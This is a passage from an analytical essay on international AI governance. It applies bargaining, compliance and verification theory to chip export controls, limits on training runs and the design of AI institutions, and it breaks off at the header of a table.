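Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, thought this argument differed from his own in emphasis rather than logic, and noted that Krasner had admitted this. Institutions can solve shared problems and still give some members much more than others. The objection therefore leaves Keohane's account of why states want institutions largely intact. It does more damage to proposals that list an institution's tasks without saying who would get what.

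### What an AI institution would divide

Almost every task in the AI typologies involves a division of this kind. Any choice of safety standards will save money for developers who already meet them. A rule that covers only the largest training runs imposes compliance costs mainly on American and Chinese companies, while a fixed fee for licensing every model would be a greater burden on small firms elsewhere. Inspectors could work in chip factories or in data centers, and the choice determines whose secrets they might see. A body that distributes AI has to decide which countries get chips, which get access to models, and on what conditions.

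Even a scientific panel has a limited number of seats, and states already take part in AI governance very unequally. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, reports a count by the United Nations' AI Advisory Body of which countries belonged to some of the most prominent international initiatives. Only the G7 countries belonged to all of them. China was missing from at least one, and more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

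The count measures presence rather than influence. A country that stays out of a voluntary initiative may lose nothing at first, but it could lose later if rich countries require products to pass the initiative's tests before they can be sold in their markets. That country's developers would then have to meet rules that other governments had written with their own companies in mind.

### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

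In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that nearly all international cooperation begins with a struggle over terms, because states have to choose an agreement before they can monitor and enforce it. His model has two stages. First, two states hold out for different versions of a deal until one gives in, and the delay hurts both. Then they carry out the chosen version, and each may be tempted to cheat.

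In the earlier example of a limit on AI training, states that cared more about the future found it easier to comply. The same patience makes the first stage harder. A patient state puts a high value on many years of better terms and loses little by waiting for them. In a simple version of the model, the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state, the worse deal is worth 0, and having no deal costs the two states c₁ and c₂ a year. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay in years is:

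delay = 1 / (r × (c₁ + c₂))

Here r is the annual rate at which the states discount the future, so a low r means they are patient. If having no deal costs each state 5 a year and r is 10 percent, the expected delay is 1 / (0.1 × 10), or one year. If r is 2 percent, the delay is five years. It is also five years if r stays at 10 percent and the yearly cost to each state falls to 1. When the states do not know each other's costs, the one that loses less from having no deal holds out longer and is more likely to get its terms.

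Designers of strong institutions face a problem because good monitoring gives states more reason to fight over an agreement's terms. Monitoring makes the agreement easier to keep, so states can expect those terms to last. Governments might spend longer arguing over a permanent AI inspectorate than over a weak one, even if none of them expected the others to cheat.

Fearon offers several cases that fit the argument. Governments usually agree quickly on joint action to steady a currency, which lasts only a short time. Russia and Japan have left their dispute over the Kuril Islands unresolved for decades, even though it has hurt trade and investment, because a border settlement is supposed to last. The decisive concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks came in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress was due to expire.

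The early nuclear arms race may be another case. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". A government that expects its lead in AI to grow could reason the same way. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Fearon concedes that it is hard to measure how much governments care about the future, and that complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements.

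The model also allows only two versions of the deal. If states can offer any division they like and know how much delay would hurt each other, theory predicts that they will usually agree at once, however patient they are. If they are unsure how much delay would hurt each other, long delays are possible again, because a state can hold out to show that waiting hurts it little. AI seems closer to the second case, since governments disagree even about how much the technology matters.

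Rules that lapse after a few years would give states less to fight over, but the advantage would be smaller if states expected the first version to become the starting point for every renewal. Fearon thinks repeated bargaining within a regime does create such precedents.

His argument also affects how to interpret the current lack of AI treaties. States that think nobody could enforce an agreement have no reason to bargain seriously over it, so they may sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Easy agreement on broad principles might therefore mean only that the principles require little or nothing of the states that sign. Where states bargain hard, they probably expect to be able to enforce the result, so a bitter dispute over the voting rules of an AI inspectorate could be an encouraging sign.

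When more than two states are negotiating, a state that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. During negotiations over the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany pressured Britain with the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. Such threats work against states whose participation is not essential. The United States and China are both essential to any serious limit on frontier AI, so neither has much reason to fear exclusion from one. Canada or Brazil would have to accept the terms on offer sooner.

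### Joining and losing

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber gave exclusion a larger role, arguing that a state may join an institution voluntarily and still end up worse off than before the institution existed. It joins because the states that benefit have what Gruber called go-it-alone power, meaning they would gain from the arrangement even without the others. Once they go ahead, the old situation is no longer available. The book's main cases are European monetary unification and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

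Gruber (2001), in *Globalization and Political Conflict*, applies the argument to trade. If enough countries open their markets to one another, a government that preferred the old system of protected markets can either open its own market or suffer from being excluded. It chooses to open, but only because the winners have removed the option it preferred.

Suppose two states, A and B, get 4 each with no AI institution. A can form a club without B, perhaps to share chips and safety research with a few allies. The club gives A 5 and leaves B with 1, because B loses suppliers and partners. A joint body that included B would be worth 10 in total.

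A's outside option is now 5 and B's is 1. These add up to 6, so the joint body creates a surplus of 4. If the states split that surplus equally, A gets 5 + 2 = 7 and B gets 1 + 2 = 3. B joins freely because 3 is better than 1, but it is worse off than when it had 4. If A had been unable to form the club, both outside options would have been 4, the surplus would have been 2, and each state would have received 5.

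The result is sensitive to what the club does to B, and to whether B has somewhere else to go:

| Situation | Outside options (A, B) | Shares of the joint body (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A cannot form a club | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| A's club harms B | 5, 1 | 7, 3 |
| A's club leaves B unharmed | 5, 4 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| A's club harms B, but B can join a rival club | 5, 3 | 6, 4 |

The joint body could perform the same functions in all four situations, testing the same models, publishing the same reports and employing the same inspectors. A functional typology would put it in the same category each time, although B's share ranges from 3 to 5. B's signature is also poor evidence that B has gained.

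A's threat to go it alone is credible only because the club gives it more than the 4 it started with. If the club gave A only 3, B could ignore the threat and wait. If the club does not harm outsiders, B ends up better off than before by joining, even though A gets the larger share. Gruber's stronger claim, that members can lose, holds only if the club makes outsiders worse off.

B might not have kept its payoff of 4 without the body. If unregulated AI would have cut everyone's payoff to 2, B gains from a body that gives it 3. Governments disagree about how dangerous unregulated AI is, so they would also disagree about whether B had lost.

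Gruber's later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004), develops the argument into a theory of design, in which states have more influence over an institution's rules if they are least dissatisfied without it or can remove the status quo as an option. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised the book's account of why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking suggests they should not, but disagreed with its explanation of why institutions had become stronger and more numerous. That dispute over the general trend matters less for AI than whether any state has go-it-alone power in the field.

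### Chips and supply chains

The United States probably does, because of its position in the supply of advanced chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have set the terms on which most of the world could buy these chips. As an American regulation, the framework needed no other country's consent. It also extended controls to the weights of AI models and added security requirements for storing advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

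Under the framework's three tiers, close allies would face few limits, most other countries would face caps on chip imports, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, would remain largely shut out. A company's treatment also depended on where it had its headquarters, according to a summary by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) openly stated the aim of having the world's AI run "on American rails". The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) called the framework one of the administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policy.

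This resembles the second row of the table. Many countries in the middle tier had been able to buy chips easily, and Washington could end that without asking them. They could then have accepted American security conditions in return for better access, and their acceptance would have looked voluntary.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Because the rule was never enforced, nobody found out whether those countries would have given in. The reversal does suggest that using go-it-alone power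 can hurt the state that uses it, at least in the view of the administration that would have had to use it.

On the same day, BIS warned industry about the risks of using certain Huawei chips. The warning is consistent with the table's last row, since a country that can buy usable chips from China has a better outside option and the United States has to offer it more. Competition between the two powers may make a global treaty less likely, but it can improve the terms for countries that both want as partners. China's World AI Cooperation Organization could also strengthen the outside option of states that want an alternative to American-led groups.

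Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, is closer to a club than the chip rule was. According to Chatham House, it explicitly bases cooperation on shared interests in secure supply and economic advantage rather than democratic solidarity or multilateral principles. Chatham House sees it as part of a shift toward coalitions of states that have useful capabilities to trade. It adds that Leicht, though doubtful about global AI agreements, thinks such an arrangement might eventually support a stronger coalition than shared values would.

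Whether Pax Silica gives its members go-it-alone power depends on how it affects outsiders. If members only make their own supplies safer, outsiders keep roughly what they had, and a later global body could still benefit everyone. If members get priority access to scarce chips and minerals, outsiders will be worse off and will have to bargain from that weaker position. A coalition formed to make its members' supplies safer could drift into claiming priority access during a shortage.

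### Paying the losers

Defenders of function-first design can reply that states know how to compensate one another. In the case where A's club harms B, the joint body gives A 7 and B 3. If A handed over 1.5, A would have 5.5 and B 4.5, and both would be better off than with no institution. A could pay in money or give way on another issue that B cares about more. The compensation could also be one of the institution's own functions, such as distributing AI through the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed.

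Institutions can make such bargains easier. Keohane argues that they bring issues together, which gives states more to trade. Fearon adds that an established regime can regulate who makes offers and when, and can make failure more embarrassing, because a breakdown in one negotiation may seem to threaten the whole regime.

A could compensate B in these ways, but it also needs a reason to. B already prefers 3 to 1, so A can get B's signature without giving anything up. A has a motive to compensate B if B controls something A needs, has a rival offer, or could do serious damage from outside the agreement. A may also do so to make B's compliance more reliable. In Fearon's model, the state that gains less from a lopsided deal is usually more tempted to break it, so a fairer division can replace some enforcement.

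Some of these motives are visible in American policy. Malaysia has an estimated 16.1 million tons of rare earth deposits, which include minerals that AI hardware depends on. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership* (2025) describes an October 2025 trade agreement in which Malaysia agreed not to impose bans or quotas on critical minerals. This is issue linkage, because the two countries bargained over minerals for AI as part of a wider trade deal. But the United States negotiated with Malaysia because Malaysia had something it wanted. A country with no minerals, chip industry or large market would have had less to offer.

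The United States is also trying to spread its AI abroad, mainly by selling it. In October 2025, the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology to foreign buyers. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the program's stated goals are to advance American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries. The department's call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) gave applicants until June 30, 2026. Buyers could still benefit, particularly if Chinese competition keeps prices down. But the program does not compensate them for accepting a rule, and the United States can withhold the technology if it dislikes a customer's policies.

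Payments without a clear return look less likely now that, as Chatham House notes, the United States has cut foreign aid and left several international organizations. Poorer countries have previously asked for a greater say over how the world's resources are shared. Keohane recalls Krasner's work on the 1970s, when developing countries sought economic regimes in which governments, rather than markets, made the decisions. Krasner traced this to their vulnerability, and warned that powerful states can destroy regimes that go against their interests. They could do the same to an AI body that let its members vote on who received computing power.

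Access to AI may also be poor compensation. *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that 750 million people lack stable electricity and more than two billion have no internet connection. For the countries where they live, free use of a frontier model might be worth less than a power station, which would cost the donor much more. The donor government may not own the model either. Industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, so a government that promised to share such models would have to buy access or compel companies to provide it.

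Compensation between the United States and China raises a different problem. Each could damage the other by staying out of an agreement, so both have a motive to offer concessions for one they think they need. Advanced chips would be an obvious request for China, but they are also what Washington is most afraid to hand over, because they could strengthen a military rival. Lower tariffs or market access would be safer to offer, if Beijing thought them enough in return for its restraint.

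For most other countries, the size of any payment would depend on how much trouble they could cause. A state that might host AI developers beyond the reach of the rules could demand a large payment for keeping them out, while a poorer state with no data centers could demand very little, even if it needed the money more. These incentives would tend to make a benefit-sharing fund reward the ability to cause harm, and its founders would need some other motive to distribute the money according to need.

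## The objection from missing enforcement power

Realists doubt that a powerful state will keep an agreement that seriously harms its interests, since nobody can force it to. Yet legal scholars and political scientists who studied treaties in the early 1990s found that states generally did what they had promised, and that punishment had little to do with it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes were prominent in this group, known as the managerial school because it saw violations as problems to manage rather than offenses to punish. If they were right, the designers of an AI institution can worry much less about penalties.

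### Why good compliance proves little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding of high compliance but draw a different conclusion from it. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states rarely spend a long time negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break, so high compliance may only show that they sign easy ones.

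Depth of cooperation is how much a treaty changes what states do. By this measure, several famous agreements were shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and let the Soviets finish those they had begun. Its 1979 successor allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

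In trade, deeper cooperation came with stronger enforcement. Under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization brought much more demanding rules, and it authorizes retaliation unless its members unanimously object.

Arms control fits the argument less well. The agreements at the end of the Cold War were deep, and one cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, yet they made no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have kept building the weapons was disappearing. This may be true, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because one could explain away any deep agreement without enforcement by saying that its members no longer wanted what they gave up.

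They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The same could happen with AI. If safety testing became very cheap, or customers refused to buy untested models, a testing rule that is demanding now would become easy to follow, and governments could keep it without any threat of punishment.

### How much punishment a deeper rule needs

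The link between depth and punishment comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game behind the earlier example of a limit on AI training, in which two states decide every year whether to comply or cheat. Besides δ, the weight a state puts on next year's payoff, it needs three symbols:

- R is what each state gets in a year when both comply.
- T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating on a partner that complies.
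- P is what each gets in a year after the agreement has collapsed.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A state that always complies gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T in the first year. If its partner then notices and never complies again, the cheater gets P in every later year. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

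Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a state gains in a year of cheating, and the denominator is what it loses when its partner stops complying.

A shallow deal might have developers publish safety test results before they release a model. With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 3, the threshold is 0.5. A deep deal might ban training runs above a certain size, with T = 12, R = 6 and P = 3. The deep deal is better for both states, since each gains 3 a year over having no deal, compared with 1 under the shallow deal. But the temptation has grown faster than the reward, so the threshold rises to about 0.67.

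If cheating goes unseen for L years, the cheater collects T for all of those years before P begins. The condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With L = 3, the required δ is the cube root of the old threshold:

| Deal | Lowest δ if discovery takes one year | Lowest δ if discovery takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow (T = 5, R = 4, P = 3) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Deep (T = 12, R = 6, P = 3) | 0.67 | 0.87 |
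| Deep, with a stronger penalty (T = 12, R = 6, P = 0) | 0.50 | 0.79 |

In the last row, an enforcer can push a cheater's payoff down to 0 instead of 3, and the deep deal then needs no more patience than the shallow one. Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of trade. When two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and δ is 0.95, they can sustain a 5 percent cut by punishing a violation for two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

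All of this assumes the partner can still punish a violation. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that this may not hold for transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes some area of economic or social life. A single violation might give the violator such a large lead that nobody could retaliate.

To include that risk in the formula, let q be the chance that a cheater gets beyond punishment and keeps T for good. If discovery takes one year, the threshold becomes (T − R)/((1 − q)(T − P)). For the deep deal, the threshold rises from 0.67 when q is zero to 0.89 when q is one in four, and it reaches 1 when q is one in three. A government that thinks a secret training run has a one-in-three chance of winning the race outright would therefore cheat on this deal however much it valued the future.

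### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Faster discovery lowers the threshold, so states that want a deep agreement have good reason to accept thorough inspections. They have seldom done so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think states hesitate because inspectors looking for cheating also see things that would help an enemy. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating and secure enough that the inspecting state would not rather exploit what it has learned.

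Leaving out discounting within a single period, their condition for keeping a deal is roughly

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone learns of it. τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest benefit the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw after a violation. G is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheater, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort.

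If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, then τ, the chance of detecting cheating, has to be at least 0.44. When spies and satellites provide a 50 percent chance, the states can make a deal without inspections. When they provide only 30 percent, the suspected state has to allow inspections that raise the chance to 44 percent. If those inspections would also show its rival how to win a conflict, the suspected state will refuse, and there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman show that without this security problem some workable deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat.

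In their clearest example, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count.

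Spies did not always detect violations. According to Downs and colleagues, Japan often secretly broke the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States missed most of the violations, though some of these concerned cruisers and island bases rather than the largest ships. Coe and Vaynman's cases show that the problem has been serious in very different settings, but they show less about how often it, rather than domestic politics or simple hostility, prevented a deal.

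The theory suggests which parts of AI development would be hardest to inspect. Monitoring is easier when the controlled object is large, slow to make and unlike civilian goods, and when few other secrets are nearby.

Data centers are fairly easy to detect because they are big buildings that use a lot of power and depend on chips from a few suppliers. Training runs are harder to verify, since an outsider can see that a data center is busy but not what it is computing. An inspector who looked more closely could learn the developer's methods. Leicht notes that a government may have strategic reasons to hide even the number of a model's parameters or the computing power used to train it. Inspecting model weights is the riskiest, because an inspector who can copy them has the model itself. An agreement to count chips and data centers is therefore much more plausible than one that lets foreigners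 examine a leading model.

Researchers are trying to ease this problem with technology. One idea is to build chips that use cryptography to confirm how much computing a developer has done without revealing its purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers how this might work in an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and a joint secretariat would compare chip records with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Daley's main requirement is "filterability", meaning that the system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors have kept.

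The technology has not reached that point. Researchers have recently measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley points out that this does not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. Even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is, and an adversary could store them until it had better AI to analyze them. The limit would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, and reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer.

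Better technology may not settle the matter. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that required inspections. Leicht similarly argues that recent progress has made AI verification more technically feasible but not acceptable to governments this suspicious of each other. Daley adds that better analysis can make agreement harder, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run also help an inspector infer secrets.

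### Restraining the leading states

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three arrangements that states might choose for military AI. The arrangements differ mainly in how much they require of the strongest states.

| Arrangement | Who gives something up | Closest precedent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation, with norms of use among the AI powers | Mostly states outside a small club | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Club members keep taking risks to get ahead of one another |
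| Verifiable limits on development | The AI powers as well as everyone else | None that bound major powers in a comparable way | Inspectors find cheating too late, or a major power refuses inspection |
| International monopoly | Every state, to a single body that develops the technology | The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, which failed | One state captures the body, or builds a rival in secret |

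Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible regime because it preserves the advantages of the states that would have to enforce it. A realist would agree, and add that such a regime leaves those states free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would be enough if the race became less dangerous over time, as the nuclear arms race did once an extra warhead made little difference. If each advance in AI keeps rewarding the developer that takes the most risk, even a small group of states could cause a disaster.

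They argue against verifiable limits from history, finding no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons does not count, in their view, because the major powers had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. But their argument depends heavily on the condition about substitutes. Their own list of treaties includes the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and accepted inspections. Both had other ways to deliver nuclear warheads, so the case is consistent with the claim, but it shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks on important weapons. Agreement on AI limits may likewise depend on whether a state could give up the largest training runs and still get most of the security it wants from smaller systems.

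Verifiable limits also depend on timing. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors need four to find it, the violator will already have the model and may have copied it elsewhere. Even if inspectors found the run after one month, other states would need a way to stop it in the remaining two.

Giving the international body a monopoly on large clusters of chips would make inspection easier, because inspectors would have to find other clusters but would not have to learn what anyone was computing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to stop a state from seizing the body. Its computers could require a digital key from each major power before a training run begins, or they could be located where any major power could destroy them. Either method would avoid the need for a world police force. However, states would first have to give up their own programs, and the leading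 state would have the least reason to agree.

### Who could punish a leading AI state

The two leading powers, the United States and China, are for the most part the only states that can punish each other. The United Nations Security Council could not authorize sanctions on either, because each has a veto. Smaller states have little to threaten them with. Even Taiwan, which makes a very large share of the world's advanced chips, could hardly cut off American companies while it depends on the United States for its defense.

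The United States has the stronger means, through its control over chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centers, chip foundries and exporters also have to investigate who owns their customers. The license requirement does not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online retailers use.

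The rule also affects countries that are not under an embargo. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers likely routes for diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement if the exporter reports the sale. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system. Malaysia is on the list even though it had promised the United States a year earlier not to restrict its exports of critical minerals.

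This is real enforcement power, but one government holds it and uses it for its own policy. No other state has to agree that a violation took place. The controls also do little to sustain an international agreement unless the United States ties them to one. Suppose the deep deal's numbers apply to China and the controls cost it 2 a year. If the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, T falls to 10, R to 4 and P to 1, so the threshold stays at 0.67. If it lifts them while China complies and restores them when it finds cheating, only P falls, to 1, and the threshold drops to 6/11, or about 0.55. The November rule is closer to the first case, because its purpose is to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

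Washington can also loosen its controls alone. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. Another measure, which expanded export restrictions to cover affiliates of blacklisted companies, was in effect for about six weeks in 2025 before Washington suspended it for a year. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says China suspended its new export controls on rare earths in exchange. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

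That exchange suggests China can also do harm that the United States wants to avoid. In principle, the two could enforce an AI agreement by threatening to restrict exports, with China withholding minerals and the United States withholding chips. So far they have used such threats to bargain over trade. A government that lifts a penalty in exchange for minerals one year will find it harder to convince anyone the next year that it is reserving that penalty for AI violations.

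### Violations that call for help

In passages that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes trace most violations to unclear treaties, governments that lack the capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control. They propose better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They also consider sanctions a suspect way to enforce treaties, because only major powers can impose them alone and because they work best against weak countries. The November chip rule illustrates their point by threatening countries such as Thailand and Brazil.

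This reply works well for agreements on safety testing, incident reporting and technical standards. Governments could honestly disagree about whether a heavily modified model counts as a new one, or how to measure a training run spread across several data centers. A country might also adopt a testing standard but have nobody qualified to run the tests. In these cases, an institution that clarified the rules and lent out experts would probably achieve more than one that imposed fines.

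It works less well when a government understands a rule, is able to follow it, and gains by breaking it. The European Community's subsidies for wheat flour and pasta broke trade rules, and few people attributed this to confusion about the rules. Rich countries could have monitored their own fishing fleets but saw little reason to restrain them while other countries overfished. AI companies could press their governments not to restrain them either if they thought foreign competitors were ignoring a limit.

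One of the managerial school's favorite cases also involved more punishment than it seems to. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit oil discharges from tankers at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and nearly all complied even though the tanks were expensive. A missing tank is much easier to spot than a discharge in the open ocean. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

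A similar system might work for commercial AI. Countries could stop companies from selling models without a safety certificate, or stop data centers from connecting chips that cannot report their use. No central body would have to punish anyone. But this would put pressure only on companies that need foreign customers, not on military laboratories, which don't need them.

### Enforcement by the other parties

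Defenders of institutions can also point out that the repeated game has no central enforcer. A cheater's only punishment is that its partner stops complying. Downs and colleagues accept that such decentralized enforcement is often the most effective kind, so their argument does not require a world government.

Reciprocity should work for AI agreements when the parties can withhold the benefits from one another. If two countries accept each other's safety certificates and one starts issuing them dishonestly, the other can stop accepting them, and the first country's developers lose a market. A state that misuses an alert channel can expect to receive fewer useful warnings. In these cases, the victim of a violation can respond quickly, and the violator gains nothing that would let it ignore the response.

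Reciprocity is a poor way to enforce safety measures that mainly protect the country that takes them. If the United States stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities, China would gain little by stopping its own tests in response. But neither country would have much reason to stop tests that protect it, so an agreement on them may not need much enforcement.

Limits on large training runs are hard to enforce. The other side's natural response to a violation is to start an equally large run. That works if it discovers the violation early and has enough chips to catch up, but not if the violator's lead is already decisive. Daley therefore thinks an agreement to give warning of large runs is more plausible than a cap, and that even this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

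Retaliation of this kind also harms states that have kept the rules. If the United States broke a limit on training and China responded by breaking it too, Canada would face the danger from both. Starting a large training run of its own would not help Canada much. It could refuse to host data centers for either country, but they could probably find another host, and Canada would lose the investment.

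## The reply that functions show where rivals can agree

Countries could fairly easily enforce an agreement to recognize each other's safety certificates, but they would struggle to enforce a limit on training runs. Defenders of function-first design can therefore reply first that whether rivals can cooperate on AI depends on the function. Even if realists show that the United States and China would never accept a cap on training, they have shown very little about whether the two countries would accept a hotline.

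Functions vary in how many secrets they expose, how much they cost, how far they shift power between states, and how much a state could gain by cheating. A government that warns a rival about a stolen model reveals one fact at little expense, and it benefits if the rival helps to contain the theft. Limits on training that are checked by inspectors expose more secrets, cost more, shift more power, and give states more to gain by cheating. If secrecy, power and cheating prevent agreement, as realists argue, they should prevent some agreements much more than others.

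### Different problems call for different institutions

Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, gave this idea a theoretical basis by arguing that the value of multilateral institutions, in which many states follow the same general rules, depends on the strategic problem the states face. Such institutions suit coordination problems, where states want to settle on a common choice and then have no reason to abandon it. They are a poor fit for collaboration problems, where each state would gain by cheating while the others comply. In the earlier example, choosing between two safety tests was a coordination problem, and limiting AI training was a collaboration problem. A general rule is enough to settle which test to use, but deterring a cheater takes penalties aimed at that cheater, and some state has to be willing to impose them.

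Martin also considers suasion problems, in which one state would do the work even if nobody else contributed, so the others leave the work to it. In NATO, for instance, the United States contributed a disproportionate share of the alliance's resources. In an assurance problem, both sides like mutual restraint best, but either will abandon it if it fears the other is about to. The table applies these types to AI, which Martin did not discuss.

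| Problem | Possible AI example | Why cooperation might fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A common format for reporting AI incidents | Each state prefers its own format | A forum for choosing one |
| Collaboration | Limits on large training runs | Each state gains by cheating | Inspections and targeted penalties |
| Suasion | Screening models for help with biological weapons | One state will do it anyway, so others do not share the cost | Something that state can offer or withhold |
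| Assurance | Keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Each side fears the other is preparing to break its word | Evidence of continued restraint |

A function can move from one row to another when beliefs change. In the earlier example of a deep deal on training, a state got 12 by cheating and 6 by complying. If governments came to see winning the race as so dangerous that they valued it at only 5, neither would want to cheat on a partner it trusted to comply. The limit would then pose an assurance problem, and evidence that the other side was complying might be enough to sustain the limit. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about whether the leading states would still prefer to cheat on a partner they trusted to comply.

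Martin's argument is only partly functional, because the strategic problem rules out some institutions and powerful states then choose whichever of the rest serves their interests. A realist could accept most of this. Martin also expects multilateral institutions to hold up better than hierarchical ones when the distribution of power changes, which should make them attractive to a leading state that expects to decline. A government that expects AI to make its lead permanent would see little value in that durability.

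States deciding how to cooperate may disagree over who gains, and they may also know different things about which arrangement would work. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, calls these the problems of distribution and information. He finds that they interfere with each other, so an arrangement can solve one but not both.

The two safety tests show how this could happen. When both states used A's test, A got 6, and when both used B's test, A got 4. Suppose A's scientists discover that B's test catches more dangerous models, which would be worth an extra 1 to each state. If A admits this and both adopt B's test, A gets 5. If A keeps quiet and both adopt A's test, A gets 6. B knows this, so it will doubt what A says about either test, even when A is being honest. A has reason to be candid only if the extra benefit of B's test is worth more than 2 to it, the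 amount it loses by giving up its own test.

This is an argument for giving scientific assessment and standard-setting to separate bodies, because governments have less reason to slant the evidence they give to a panel that makes no rules. But the separation is only partial, because governments will still slant their evidence if they expect the panel's findings to determine whose standard is adopted.

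Morrow also found that states can cooperate on such problems even if they give no weight to later payoffs (no "shadow of the future"), which helps the defenders more. Two governments that each expect the AI race to end within a few years could still agree on a format for incident reports.

### Separating functions and combining them

An invented example shows what sorting the functions can achieve. Each number in the table is a state's gain or loss compared with having no agreement, so each state's outside option is zero.

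| Function | First state | Second state | Would both accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
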